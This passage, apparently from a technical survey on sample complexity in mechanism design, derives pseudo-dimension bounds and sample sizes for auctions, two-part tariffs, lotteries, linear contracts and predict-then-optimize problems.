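If the fee is higher than the limit in the third column, the buyer buys nothing. Revenue is linear in f and u wherever the quantity stays the same, but it can jump where the quantity changes. At a unit price of 2.5 the buyer wants two units, which are worth 9 to her and cost 5 plus the fee, so she pays a fee of up to 4. When the fee rises from 3.9 to 4.1, revenue drops from 8.9 to 0. With a fee of 2.5, raising the unit price from 2.99 to 3.01 makes the buyer switch from two units to one, and revenue drops from 8.48 to 5.51.

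The example also shows the second cut in the proof. Suppose the target is 8. Where the buyer takes two units, revenue is above the target between the lines f + 2u = 8 and f + 2u = 9. Where she takes three, it is above the target between f + 3u = 8 and f + 3u = 11, and where she takes four, between f + 4u = 8 and f + 4u = 12. She never pays more than 6 for one unit, so no tariff in that case reaches the target. The tariffs that earn more than 8 therefore form three strips side by side, each with a different slope.

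For d = 2 and t = 10, the count in the proof, with the hyperplanes doubled, becomes 2ᴺ ≤ ((20N + 1)(N + 1))², which holds up to N = 27. For 100 units, t is 5,050 and the inequality holds up to N = 49, so multiplying the number of units by 25 less than doubles the bound. The true pseudo-dimension may be much smaller, since the regions in the count far outnumber the five outcomes for each buyer.

Balcan and colleagues prove in their paper on two-part tariffs that a seller who optimises a tariff on a sample always ends up at one of these abrupt drops. A buyer pays the same fee for any quantity above zero, so raising the fee may make her stay out but does not change which of those quantities she prefers. If every buyer in the sample who buys something would strictly lose by staying out, the seller can raise the fee a little without losing a sale. So at the best tariff, at least one buyer in the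 sample is indifferent between buying and staying out, and a new buyer with slightly lower values may buy nothing. This makes it particularly important to know how far the average revenue on the sample can be from the expected revenue.

The seller can still search over a grid despite the drops. With a single tariff, she can round both prices down to the grid. A lower unit price never makes the buyer take fewer units, and a lower fee never makes him leave, so the seller loses at most the rounding error times one plus the number of units. This argument fails for a menu of several tariffs. *New Guarantees for Learning Revenue Maximizing Menus of Lotteries and Two-Part Tariffs* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2023) describes a buyer who is almost indifferent between an expensive option and a cheap one. If rounding reduces the cheap option's price by slightly more, he switches to it. The paper solves this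 by lowering the prices of expensive options more than those of cheap ones, so that no buyer moves to a cheaper option. This produces a finite set of menus that contains a nearly equivalent substitute for every menu, whatever the buyers' values. The method is an alternative to bounding the pseudo-dimension, but it requires a separate argument for each family and covers only the menus in the finite set.

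### From pseudo-dimension to sample size

The 2016 paper by Balcan and colleagues uses a bound with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in a family with range U and pseudo-dimension k has an expected value of at most its sample average plus

U·√( 2k·ln(eN/k) / N ) + U·√( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ).

A seller worries about the opposite error, where expected revenue is lower than the sample average. She can apply the bound to the negated revenue functions, which have the same pseudo-dimension as the originals.

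For MBAs, k is 2. Let U = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so the seller tolerates an error of a tenth of the largest possible revenue. With N = 5,000 profiles, the two terms are 0.084 and 0.017, which add up to just over 0.1. The sum falls to 0.1 at about 5,150 profiles. A guarantee in both directions, with a failure probability of 0.025 for each, needs about 5,360. Halving ε to 0.05 gives the same 23,500 as for the posted price in the first section, which also has pseudo-dimension 2. The numbers of bidders and items do not appear in these calculations, though U usually grows with them.

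The first term comes from searching over the family, and without it 150 profiles would be enough. The first section compared the seller's empirical optimum with the best auction in the family by applying uniform convergence to both, which bounded the loss by 2ε. But the best auction does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality, which has no such term, is enough for it. Balcan and colleagues use this to obtain a smaller bound. With 5,400 profiles, it is about 0.119 instead of 0.2.

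The same formula, with the bounds of 27 and 49 for two-part tariffs, gives the following sample sizes for U = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Family | Bound on pseudo-dimension | Profiles |
|---|---|---|
| MBA | 2 | 5,150 |
| Two-part tariff, 4 units | 27 | 52,000 |
| Two-part tariff, 100 units | 49 | 91,000 |

The first section's bound, which counts 64-bit settings, requires only about 2,400 profiles for one parameter and 4,600 for two, so a seller who wants the smallest defensible sample size should compute both bounds.

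### Common mistakes

The bound O(d log(dt)) is nearly linear in the number of parameters d, but t can be so large that its logarithm matters. One example in the 2019 paper by Balcan and colleagues is a procedure for sequence alignment, which lines up two strings, such as DNA sequences, to find similar stretches. The procedure has a single parameter, and its performance on each instance is piecewise constant, with a number of boundaries t that can grow with the length of the strings. Balcan and colleagues prove that its pseudo-dimension is at least of the order of the logarithm of that length. The factor log t therefore cannot be removed from the theorem in general, even for one parameter.

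Ties cause problems in examples as well as in proofs. In the table for profiles A and B, splitting the items and selling the package tie in profile B at c = 2. The seller earns 6 if she splits the items but only 4, which is below the target, if she sells the package. If she sells the package, the columns for c = 2 and c = 2.5 show the same pattern, so the four boosts produce only three patterns. Using c = 1.9 avoids the problem, since revenue is then 3.8 in profile A and 5.8 in profile B under any tie-breaking rule.

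Ties also have to be broken consistently. In their analysis of algorithms for computational biology, Balcan and colleagues assume that the output is the same wherever the set of tied solutions is the same, which they consider typical in practice. Under this assumption, profit is linear along the hyperplanes as well as between them, as the proof requires. If a seller breaks ties with a new coin toss each time, the bids and parameters no longer determine revenue at a tie, and she has to treat the toss as part of the instance.

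Profit can be nonlinear within a region even though the buyers' choices are fixed there. This can happen with lotteries, which offer a buyer each item j independently with probability φⱼ, for a single price. Suppose that one delivery costs the seller 1, whether it contains one item or two. The expected cost of a lottery over two items is then φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₁φ₂, and the φ₁φ₂ term makes profit nonlinear.

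Balcan and colleagues restore linearity for lotteries by adding random numbers to the instance. For each item j they draw a number zⱼ uniformly between 0 and 1, and a buyer who has chosen the lottery receives the item if zⱼ is less than φⱼ, which happens with probability φⱼ. Once the values and the random numbers are fixed, the set of delivered items changes only at the hyperplanes φⱼ = zⱼ. Between these hyperplanes the cost is constant, so profit is the price minus a constant. The average profit over the random numbers equals the original profit, so a guarantee for the enlarged instances also applies to the lotteries.

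The theorem applies to affine maximiser auctions (AMAs) when they are written in the larger set of coordinates described in the previous section. Here d is the number of those coordinates, not the number of parameters the seller sets. When no such change of coordinates exists, a more general theorem allows nonlinear pieces.

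## Upper bounds for the main families of auctions and price lists

By the counting theorem, a family with d parameters and t hyperplanes per instance has pseudo-dimension O(d log(dt)). To apply the theorem, we list the comparisons that decide the outcome on one instance and check that each is linear in the parameters. The journal paper by Balcan and colleagues uses this structure to give the first sample bounds for some families and to match or improve the best earlier bounds for many others. The inequality in the proof, 2ᴺ ≤ ((2Nt + 1)(N + 1))ᵈ, gives explicit upper bounds on the pseudo-dimension for particular numbers of bidders and items.

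### Item prices and reserve prices

Suppose the seller has one copy of each of m items and posts a price for each. The buyers are additive, meaning each values a bundle at the sum of its items' values. If everyone faces the same prices, an item sells exactly when the highest value any buyer places on it is at least its price. This gives one hyperplane per item, so d and t are both m and the bound is O(m log m). The number of buyers doesn't affect the bound, because only the highest value for each item matters.

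The seller may instead charge different buyers different prices. The buyers arrive in a fixed order, and each buys what she wants from the remaining items. There are nm prices and nm comparisons between a buyer's value and her price, which gives a bound of O(nm log(nm)).

When values are not additive, the price of one item can affect the demand for another. A unit-demand buyer wants at most one item and takes the one whose value exceeds its price by the most. She has m + 1 options, including buying nothing, so C(m+1, 2) hyperplanes determine her choice. With n such buyers and common prices, the bound on the pseudo-dimension is O(m log(nm)). A buyer with arbitrary values for bundles compares 2ᵐ options, and the bound becomes O(m(m + log n)). For five buyers and ten items, moving from additive to arbitrary values raises the number of hyperplanes from 10 to about 2.6 million, but the bound only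 rises from 195 to 395. Pricing every bundle separately raises the bound much more, because the seller then sets 1,023 prices instead of ten, and the number of prices, d, appears outside the logarithm.

In a second-price auction with reserves, the seller auctions each item separately. The highest bidder wins if her bid is at least the reserve, and she pays the larger of the reserve and the second-highest bid. Each item therefore needs two comparisons, one of the reserve with the highest bid and one with the second-highest. With common reserves, d is m and t is 2m, so the bound is O(m log m). With a separate reserve for each bidder, d rises to nm, but t remains 2m because only the highest bidder's reserve matters, so the bound is O(nm log(nm)).

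### Menus of two-part tariffs

Phone companies often offer several plans, each with its own monthly fee and price per unit. With ℓ such tariffs and at most κ units per buyer, a buyer has κℓ + 1 options, including buying nothing. If the seller has enough units for everyone, each of the n buyers chooses independently of the others, so the number of hyperplanes t is n·C(κℓ+1, 2). The seller sets 2ℓ parameters, and the pseudo-dimension is O(ℓ log(nκℓ)). For one buyer, three tariffs and four units, there are 78 hyperplanes, and the pseudo-dimension is at most 127, compared with 27 for a single tariff. Giving each buyer her own menu multiplies the number of parameters by n but doesn't change the number of hyperplanes.

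The finite sets of menus that Balcan and Beyhaghi construct are an alternative here. They also help a seller who sets prices online, for one buyer after another, because a smaller set lowers her regret, which is the revenue she loses compared with the best menu in the set.

### Lotteries and production costs

An additive buyer with values vⱼ expects to gain v₁φ₁ + … + vₘφₘ − p from a lottery that offers each item j with probability φⱼ for a price p. This gain is linear in the probabilities and the price, so for a menu of ℓ lotteries over m items, C(ℓ+1, 2) hyperplanes in ℓ(m + 1) dimensions determine which lottery she picks, if any. If each item costs a fixed amount to produce, the expected cost is also linear, and the theorem applies directly.

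Other costs can make the expected profit nonlinear, as in the earlier example where a delivery costs the seller 1 regardless of how many items it contains. Suppose Ann values two items at 5 and 4, and the lottery offers them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 for a price of 3. She expects to gain 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so she buys. The seller makes no delivery with probability 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2, so the expected cost is 0.8 and the expected profit is 2.2.

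To restore linearity, the seller adds the random numbers described earlier to the instance, here z₁ and z₂ for Ann, and item j is delivered when zⱼ < φⱼ. If the draw is (0.7, 0.2), Ann gets only item 2, and the profit is 3 − 1 = 2. If it is (0.8, 0.9), she gets nothing and the profit is 3. The average over all draws is 0.8 · 2 + 0.2 · 3 = 2.2, which equals the earlier expected profit.

With the draw fixed at (0.7, 0.2), the cost changes only along parts of the lines φ₁ = 0.7 and φ₂ = 0.2. A menu of ℓ lotteries has m such hyperplanes for each lottery, so

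t = C(ℓ+1, 2) + mℓ,

and the bound is O(ℓm log(ℓm)). With three lotteries and two items, the extra hyperplanes raise the limit on the pseudo-dimension from 164 to 175.

To use the device, the seller draws m numbers for each recorded buyer before she starts searching, and uses the same numbers to evaluate every menu. If she drew new numbers for each menu, profit on an instance would no longer depend only on the parameters, and the count would not apply. Once she has chosen a menu, she can run the lotteries with new numbers.

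### Auctions with reserves and boosts

A VCG-style auction solves n + 1 optimisation problems that compare allocations, and its revenue is linear as long as all n + 1 solutions stay the same. Counting one hyperplane for each pair of allocations in each problem gives (n + 1)·C((n+1)ᵐ, 2) hyperplanes, which is more than some families require.

In a mixed bundling auction with reserve prices (MBARP), the seller sets m reserves and one boost for giving everything to one bidder. For any fixed set of unsold items, the reserves add the same amount to every way of dividing up the rest, so the best unboosted division depends only on the bidders' values. Each problem therefore has one candidate for each of the 2ᵐ possible sets of unsold items, plus the sale of the whole package to the bidder who values it most. So t is at most (n + 1)·4ᵐ, and the bound is O(m(m + log n)). Comparing all allocations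 would have given O(m² log n). For five bidders and ten items, the pseudo-dimension is at most 441.

A λ-auction has a separate boost for every allocation, so every allocation remains a candidate. Its bound is O(m(n+1)ᵐ log n), because d is (n+1)ᵐ and the logarithm of t is of order m log n. If the seller may boost only the q allocations on a fixed list, the most valuable unlisted allocation is again the only unlisted candidate. Each problem then has q + 1 candidates, and the bound is O(q log(nq)), which does not grow with the number of items. With five bidders and 20 boosts, the pseudo-dimension is at most 594. For U = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the explicit bound used earlier then requires about a million profiles. With all 60 million boosts, the upper bound on the pseudo-dimension is about seven billion.

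### Removing the division by bidder weights

Affine maximiser auctions (AMAs) and virtual valuation combinatorial auctions (VVCAs) need the change of coordinates mentioned earlier because their payments divide by the bidder weights. In the lopsided sale between Ann and Bob, revenue is 0.9w when Bob's weight w is below about 2.67, and 2.4/w above that. If we describe each auction by two numbers, x = w and y = 1/w, revenue is 0.9x on one side of the line x ≈ 2.67 and 2.4y on the other, so it is piecewise linear in the plane with a single boundary.

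For a general AMA, let a₋ᵢ be the allocation that the auction would choose without bidder i. Her payment is the sum over the other bidders j of

(wⱼ/wᵢ) · [ vⱼ(a₋ᵢ) − vⱼ(a*) ],

plus λ(a₋ᵢ)/wᵢ − λ(a*)/wᵢ. The weights and boosts enter only through the ratios wⱼ/wᵢ and the scaled boosts λ(a)/wᵢ, which therefore serve as the new coordinates.

The comparisons between allocations must be linear in the same coordinates. The auction prefers a to a′ when w₁v₁(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a) + λ(a) exceeds the same total for a′. Dividing both totals by w₁ preserves their order and leaves only ratios and scaled boosts, so the n(n − 1) ratios and n(n+1)ᵐ scaled boosts are enough. With two bidders and two items, there are 20 coordinates for the 11 original parameters. If the seller has production costs, the coordinates must also include the n numbers 1/wᵢ.

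Most points in the larger space do not correspond to any auction. In the example, the auctions lie on the curve xy = 1, so a point such as x = 2, y = 3 is not an auction. The bound is still valid, because every pattern that some AMA produces also appears in the larger space, and a limit on the patterns there therefore applies to AMAs too. But the bound may be loose, since it is n times the bound for λ-auctions although an AMA has only n more parameters.

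The table lists the bounds for each family, assuming additive buyers unless noted otherwise. In the VVCA and AMA rows, coordinates are counted after the change of variables.

| Family | Dimension d | Hyperplanes t per instance | Bound on pseudo-dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item prices, common | m | m | O(m log m) |
| Item prices, buyer-specific | nm | nm | O(nm log(nm)) |
| Item prices, common, unit-demand buyers | m | n·C(m+1, 2) | O(m log(nm)) |
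| Item prices, common, arbitrary values | m | n·C(2ᵐ, 2) | O(m(m + log n)) |
| Item prices, buyer-specific, arbitrary values | nm | n·C(2ᵐ, 2) | O(nm(m + log n)) |
| Second-price, common reserves | m | 2m | O(m log m) |
| Second-price, bidder-specific reserves | nm | 2m | O(nm log(nm)) |
| ℓ two-part tariffs, up to κ units, any values | 2ℓ | n·C(κℓ+1, 2) | O(ℓ log(nκℓ)) |
| ℓ lotteries, one buyer | ℓ(m+1) | C(ℓ+1, 2) + mℓ | O(ℓm log(ℓm)) |
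| MBARP, any values | m + 1 | at most (n+1)·4ᵐ | O(m(m + log n)) |
| λ-auction with q listed boosts, any values | q | (n+1)·C(q+1, 2) | O(q log(nq)) |
| VVCA, any values | order n²·2ᵐ | at most (n+1)²ᵐ⁺¹ | O(n²m·2ᵐ log n) |
| λ-auction, any values | (n+1)ᵐ | at most (n+1)²ᵐ⁺¹ | O(m(n+1)ᵐ log n) |
| AMA, any values | order n(n+1)ᵐ | at most (n+1)²ᵐ⁺¹ | O(nm(n+1)ᵐ log n) |

For five bidders and ten items, the limits are about 38 billion for AMAs and 2.5 million for VVCAs, so restricting boosts to single bidders' bundles reduces the limit by a factor of about 15,000. λ-auctions and VVCAs do need exponentially many samples in the worst case, so the exponential growth is not only a weakness of the proof. The bounds in the rows for additive buyers improve when a buyer's values for different items are independent.

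### The earlier bound for AMAs

In 2016, Balcan and colleagues bounded the Rademacher complexity of AMAs directly. They split revenue into n + 1 parts. For each bidder i there is one part, W₋ᵢ/wᵢ, which comes from the best weighted total without her. The last part is everything the seller subtracts to keep the auction truthful. The argument then relies on the fact that the Rademacher complexity of a sum is at most the sum of the Rademacher complexities. For two parts f and g, this is because

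max over A of Σ σᵢ(f + g) ≤ max over A of Σ σᵢf + max over A of Σ σᵢg.

On the right-hand side, each part can use the weights and boosts that best fit the random signs, although a real auction must use the same ones for all its parts. The n + 1 errors also add up. In the region count, the n + 1 optimisation problems only multiply the number of hyperplanes, which adds a log(n + 1) inside the bound.

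Up to logarithmic factors, the 2016 sample size for AMAs, VVCAs and λ-auctions is

N = [ (U/ε) · nᵐ · √m · (U + n^(m/2)) ]².

For AMAs, the region count gives a sufficient sample size N of order (U/ε)²·(nm(n+1)ᵐ log n + ln(1/δ)). With five bidders, adding an item multiplies this sample size by about 6. It multiplies the sample size in the 2016 bound by about 125 if n^(m/2) is much larger than U, and by about 25 if U is much larger. With five bidders, ten items and U = 1, the factor multiplying (U/ε)² is about 5 × 10⁹ in the region-count bound and 10²² in the 2016 bound.

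The older formula also depends on the currency unit. Switching from dollars to cents leaves U/ε unchanged but multiplies the U inside the bracket by 100, so the formula can require up to 10,000 times as many records for the same problem. The region count depends on U and ε only through their ratio, and it places no limit on the size of the weights or boosts.

The bound for MBARPs also improved. In 2016 it was of order (U/ε)²·(m³ log n · log(U/ε) + log(1/δ)), and counting regions replaces the term m³ log n · log(U/ε) with m² + m log n.

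### One price for many buyers

A seller of software licences can supply any number of buyers. If she charges all n of them the same price p, her revenue is p times the number of buyers whose value is at least p. This family has one parameter, like the mixed bundling auction, but its pseudo-dimension grows with n instead of staying at 2. *Auctions with Price Predictions* (Prasad, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the pseudo-dimension lies between ⌊log₂(n/2)⌋ and a constant times log n, where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down.

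The upper bound again comes from counting intervals of prices. While k buyers remain, revenue rises with slope k, and it drops each time the price passes a buyer's value. On each instance, revenue can therefore rise past a target and fall back below it at most n times. These crossings divide the prices into at most 2nN + 1 intervals over N instances, so shattering the instances requires 2ᴺ ≤ 2nN + 1.

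For the lower bound, Prasad and colleagues construct instances on which almost every tooth of this sawtooth matters. Consider 16 buyers, a target revenue of $10 and eight prices, $10/(k − ½) for each even k from 2 to 16. Revenue is above the target if k buyers accept the price and below it if only k − 1 do. For k = 16, the price is about $0.65 and the two revenues are $10.32 and $9.68.

An instance can have either k or k − 1 buyers at each price, independently of the other prices. The number of buyers falls from 16 or 15 to 14 or 13 and so on as the price rises, so some set of values produces each combination of choices. Three instances have eight possible patterns of above and below, and each of the eight prices can produce a different one, so the family shatters them. With 1,024 buyers, the same construction shatters nine instances, and the interval count rules out shattering 15.

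If values lie between 0 and H, the bound implies that on the order of (log n + log(1/δ))/ε² past markets are enough to find a price whose expected revenue is within εnH of that of the best single price. Prasad and colleagues point out that nH may be much larger than the revenue a seller can hope for. With 1,000 potential buyers and values up to $100, an error of 1 per cent of nH is $1,000, which is the entire revenue if the best price is usually about $50 and attracts 20 buyers. The best single price may also earn less than prices chosen separately for each market.

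A seller can narrow this second gap by letting the price depend on public information, such as the region or the season. If the price rules she considers have pseudo-dimension D, Prasad and colleagues show that their revenues have pseudo-dimension O(D log n). On each instance, revenue is above the target exactly when the rule's price falls into one of at most n intervals, which can be checked with 2n comparisons between the price and fixed numbers. Over N instances, Sauer's lemma limits the joint outcomes of all 2nN comparisons to (2enN/D)ᴰ. Shattering the instances requires at least 2ᴺ outcomes, so N is O(D log n). The seller must fix the rule before she sees the current bids, because otherwise buyers could influence their own price.

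### Linear contracts

The same counting applies to contracts. Under a linear contract, an employer pays an agent a share α of the sales the agent generates. The agent picks the effort level that maximises his pay minus his cost. Suppose he can choose between no effort, moderate effort with expected sales of 100 at a cost of 20, and high effort with expected sales of 160 at a cost of 44. He starts working at α = 0.2 and moves to high effort at α = 0.4, where both levels leave him with 20. These shares are the agent's critical values.

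The employer pays the agent a share α of the sales and keeps the remaining (1 − α). For one agent, her profit is zero when α is below 0.2, jumps to 80 at 0.2, falls to 60 as α approaches 0.4, jumps to 96 at 0.4, and then declines to zero at α = 1. An instance is an agent with his costs and expected sales. If each agent has at most k critical values of α, where profit can jump, then the profit from each agent crosses a fixed target at most 2k times. The crossings for N agents divide the range of α into at most 2kN + 1 intervals, so shattering N agents requires 2ᴺ ≤ 2kN + 1, and the pseudo-dimension is O(log k).

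This is the right order of growth, by an argument like the one for uniform prices. Profit exceeds a target z when expected sales exceed z/(1 − α), which rises with α. Given k different shares, we can therefore choose an agent's costs so that its expected sales increase with α but are slightly above or below this level at each share, in any pattern we like. With about log₂ k such agents, we can make every pattern of profits above and below z occur at one of the k shares.

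An agent who chooses which of m tasks to perform has 2ᵐ possible sets of tasks. Each set is his best choice over at most one range of shares, so the number of critical values, k, can be very large but is below 2ᵐ. The pseudo-dimension is therefore at most of order m.

### Auctions that are not truthful

In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid, so she gains nothing by bidding her full value and has to learn how much less to bid. Suppose Ann bids a fraction β of her value v, and h is the highest rival bid. She gains (1 − β)v if βv is at least h, and nothing otherwise. As β rises, her gain jumps up once and then falls, so this family of strategies has pseudo-dimension at most 2. If she uses a separate fraction for each of k ranges of values, the pseudo-dimension is at most 2k, because each record involves only one fraction.

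Ann's records are useful only while her rivals keep bidding the same way. To analyse all the bidders together, let an instance be a full profile of values and let the parameters be the n fractions β₁, …, βₙ. Bidder i wins if βᵢvᵢ is higher than every other βⱼvⱼ. Her gain is therefore linear in each region formed by n − 1 hyperplanes, and the pseudo-dimension is O(n log n). For five bidders, the pseudo-dimension is at most 77.

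One can therefore look for approximate equilibria on a sample. Suppose that, for every choice of fractions, each bidder's average gain on the sample is within ε of its expected value. If no bidder could have raised their average gain on the sample by more than η by switching to another fraction, then no bidder can raise their expected gain on new instances by more than η + 2ε with such a switch. The guarantee does not cover switches to other kinds of strategy, such as bidding a smaller fraction of high values than of low ones.

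The seller's revenue is the largest of the βᵢvᵢ, so its pseudo-dimension is also O(n log n). But records of a first-price auction contain bids, not values. If the seller introduces a reserve price, bidders will change their fractions, and the old bids will no longer be draws from the distribution she faces. She could try to recover the values by assuming the recorded bids came from an equilibrium, but the sample bounds do not cover the error that arises if this assumption is wrong.

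## Bounding the decision first and the payoff second

When we count regions, we track how revenue changes as the parameters move. We can also analyse the allocation first and revenue second. Once we know what every buyer in the sample takes, revenue is usually a simple function of the prices. For example, if a posted price of p leads to 40 sales, revenue is 40p. The harder part is determining which allocations the prices can produce.

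Morgenstern and Roughgarden treat the allocation as a label from a finite set. They bound the number of ways the family of auctions can label N instances. They then bound the number of patterns of payoffs above and below given thresholds that auctions with the same labelling can produce. The product of the two bounds limits the total number of patterns.

### Linear separability and compression

A family of decision rules is *linearly separable* in *a* dimensions if all the rules share a function *ψ* that maps each pair of an instance *v* and a label *y* to a vector of *a* numbers, and each rule has its own weight vector *w* such that its decision on *v* is the unique label *y* with the highest score *w*·*ψ*(*v*, *y*).

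Item prices for one buyer fit this definition. The label is the bundle she buys. The vector ψ has one entry per item, equal to 1 if the bundle contains the item and 0 otherwise, and a last entry equal to her value for the bundle. With weights −p₁, …, −pₘ and 1, the score is her value minus the bundle's price, which she maximises. Her value for a bundle is a single entry, so a is m + 1 however she values bundles. A price for the package of all items needs only two dimensions.

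Linear separability gives a *compression scheme*, which limits the number of labellings. A scheme of size a keeps at most a of the N labelled instances and reconstructs all N labels from them. For one posted price, a scheme of size two keeps the lowest value among the buyers who bought and the highest among those who did not. Any price between these two values gives every buyer in the sample the right label.

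Each labelling comes from some choice of kept records and their labels, so with L possible labels there are at most

C(N, a) · Lᵃ

labellings. For a posted price and 1,000 records this is about two million. The true number is 1,001, but both are tiny next to 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved in 2014 that linear separability in a dimensions gives a compression scheme of size a. Each recorded instance v with label y gives a difference ψ(v, y) − ψ(v, y′) for every other label y′. A weight vector reproduces the labels exactly when its product with every difference is positive. Let u be the point nearest the origin in the smallest convex set that contains all the differences. Some weight vector reproduces the labels, so the set does not contain the origin and u is not zero. The vector u also reproduces the labels, because if its product with some difference were not positive, moving from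 u towards that difference would lead closer to the origin.

Because u lies on the boundary of a set in a-dimensional space, it is a weighted average of at most a of the differences, which come from at most a records. The scheme keeps those records, and they are enough to recover u and label the whole sample, since u is also the weighted average of their differences that lies nearest the origin.

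### From labels to revenue

Suppose that the decisions are linearly separable in a dimensions and that, for any fixed labelling of the sample, the revenue functions that remain have pseudo-dimension at most b. They produce about Nᵇ patterns at most, so shattering N instances requires

2ᴺ ≤ (N·L)ᵃ · Nᵇ,

and the pseudo-dimension is O((a + b) log(a + b) + a log L).

For one buyer facing item prices, L is 2ᵐ and a is m + 1. Revenue is the sum of the prices of the items she buys, which is linear in the prices, so b is at most m + 1. The bound is O(m²) for arbitrary values. With ten items it is 231, while counting regions gives 370. Counting regions requires a hyperplane for every pair of bundles, about L²/2 in total, whereas compression uses only the L labels. Because these counts appear inside a logarithm, the bounds differ by at most a factor of two.

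One reason Morgenstern and Roughgarden concentrated on such simple prices is a 2014 result by Babaioff and colleagues. For one additive buyer with independent item values, either the best item prices or the best package price earns at least a sixth of the optimal revenue. A seller who doesn't know the distribution can fit both to a polynomial-size sample of her records and keep the better one to earn close to that sixth.

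### Many buyers served in turn

When several buyers arrive one after another and each chooses from what is left, the outcome does not maximise any obvious total. Suppose two items are priced at 2 each. Ann comes first, wants only one item, and values item 1 at 5 and item 2 at 4. Bob wants only item 1, which he values at 9. Ann takes item 1 for a surplus of 3, and Bob gets nothing. Maximising total surplus would give Ann item 2 and Bob item 1, for a total of 2 + 7 = 9.

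The reduction to a single buyer multiplies each buyer's score by an importance factor that shrinks sharply along the queue. With a factor of 100 for Ann and 1 for Bob, the actual outcome scores 300 and the alternative 207. (The factors printed in the paper grow along the queue, but the argument works only if they shrink.) No fixed factors work for every possible near-tie. But the count involves only N instances and 2ᴺ price lists, so if there are no ties, there is a smallest gap, and the factors can be chosen to suit it.

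The combined score has n(m + 1) dimensions if each buyer has her own prices. If the prices are common, the buyers' vectors are added together, so it has only m + 1. L is now the number of allocations, (n+1)ᵐ. The bounds are O(nm² log n) for separate prices and O(m² log n) for common ones. For a package price, the bounds are O(n log n) if each buyer has her own and O(1) if the price is common.

For common item prices, Morgenstern and Roughgarden report a bound of O(m²), without the log n, and Balcan and colleagues repeat it in their 2018 paper. The argument merges all allocations that sell the same items, since revenue depends only on which items are sold, and counts 2ᵐ labels. But the merged label is no longer the argmax of a linear score, and the kept records must carry the original labels. An example with two items shows that the bound without n is false for arbitrary values.

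Let item 2 cost 4, and let the price of item 1 be one of 1.1, 1.2, ..., 1.8. Eight buyers arrive in order. Buyer k wants either item 1 alone, which she values at 0.05 more than the k-th price, or only the pair, which she values at 4.05 more than the k-th price. At the k-th price, the earlier buyers all decline, buyer k buys, and nobody after her can buy because everyone needs item 1. Revenue is below 2 if she wanted item 1 alone and above 5 if she wanted the pair. We can choose each buyer's type separately in each instance, so we can construct three instances on which the eight prices produce all eight patterns of revenue above or below a target of 3. In the same way, n buyers give a pseudo-dimension of at least ⌊log₂ n⌋. This is consistent with the bound O(m(m + log n)) from counting regions.

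### Closing the gap for additive buyers

The two-stage count is far too large for additive buyers. With one additive buyer, ten items and 100 records, each price has 101 possible positions among the 100 recorded values for its item, so the prices produce at most 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, labellings. The compression bound is 2 × 10⁴⁷. This exceeds 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰, so the bound cannot rule out that the family shatters all 100 records.

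The excess comes from the labels on the kept records. The compression bound allows any of 2¹⁰ bundles as the label for each of the 11 records, which gives about 10³³ combinations. But each of the 10 prices has only 12 possible positions among the records' 11 values for that item, so the prices can produce at most 12¹⁰ of these combinations, about 6 × 10¹⁰.

Morgenstern and Roughgarden avoided the problem with a direct argument for additive buyers that treats each item separately. It gives O(m log m) for common prices and O(nm log(nm)) for separate ones, instead of O(m²) and O(nm² log n). They left open whether a compression argument could do as well. Balcan and colleagues showed that it can, by counting the labels on the kept records with hyperplanes. They call a family *(d, t₁, t₂)-divisible* if it has d parameters and

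- for every instance, t₁ hyperplanes cut the parameter space into regions where the label is constant;
- for every instance and every fixed label, t₂ hyperplanes cut it into regions where profit is linear.

A divisible family is also (d, t₁ + t₂)-delineable. The a kept records together contribute a·t₁ hyperplanes, which make fewer than d(a·t₁)ᵈ regions, and the labels on those records are constant in each region. So the number of ways to label them is at most

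ω = min{ Lᵃ, d(a·t₁)ᵈ },

and the pseudo-dimension is O((d + a) log(d + a) + d log t₂ + log ω). For common item prices and additive buyers, d and t₁ are m, a is m + 1 and t₂ is 1, which gives O(m log m). For a single buyer with arbitrary values, t₁ is exponential in m, and the bound returns to O(m²).

### Predicting costs and then optimising

Bounding decisions first is also useful when an optimiser relies on a statistical model's predictions. A navigation service might predict the travel time on each street from the weather and time of day, then send the driver along the route with the lowest predicted total. The driver cares about how many minutes a bad route wastes, not about the prediction error itself.

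El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, bound the number of samples for this setting. An instance is a pair (x, c) of s observed features and r costs, which become known only later. A model predicts costs ĉ from x, and a solver picks the decision y(ĉ) that minimises ĉ·y over a known feasible set. The loss, which Elmachtoub and Grigas introduced as the "smart predict-then-optimize" loss, is the extra cost of that decision:

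loss = c·y(ĉ) − c·y(c).

It is never negative, and U now stands for its largest possible value.

Suppose two routes take 30 and 40 minutes. Predictions of 50 and 90 minutes are badly wrong, but the driver still takes the faster route, so the loss is 0. Predictions of 33.9 and 34 also give a loss of 0, but predictions of 34.1 and 34 give a loss of 10. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) note in *Beyond Prediction Residuals* that a large error may leave the decision unchanged, while a small one that crosses a boundary can cause a large loss. Ordinary classification is a special case of this loss, with one decision per class and a loss of 1 for a wrong class. As with classifiers, a small change in the model can make the loss jump.

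Once the decision is fixed, the loss on an instance is a constant, so the payoff needs no separate bound and we only need to count the labellings. If the feasible set is a polyhedron, the solver can always choose one of its L corners, so the corners serve as the labels.

The counterpart of VC dimension for more than two labels is the *Natarajan dimension*. A family shatters a set of inputs in this sense if it has two members g₁ and g₂ that disagree on every input and, for every subset, a member that agrees with g₁ on the subset and with g₂ on the rest. The Natarajan dimension k is the size of the largest such set. With two labels it equals the VC dimension. A family of Natarajan dimension k can label N inputs in at most Nᵏ·L²ᵏ ways. Massart's lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity of any M vectors of losses by U·√(2 ln M / N), so with probability at least 1 − δ every model's expected loss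 is at most its sample average plus

2U·√( 2k·ln(N·L²) / N ) + U·√( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ).

A linear model predicts ĉ = Bx, where the matrix B has rs entries. The score of corner y is −(Bx)·y, which is linear in the entries of B, so the decisions are linearly separable in rs dimensions and k is at most rs.

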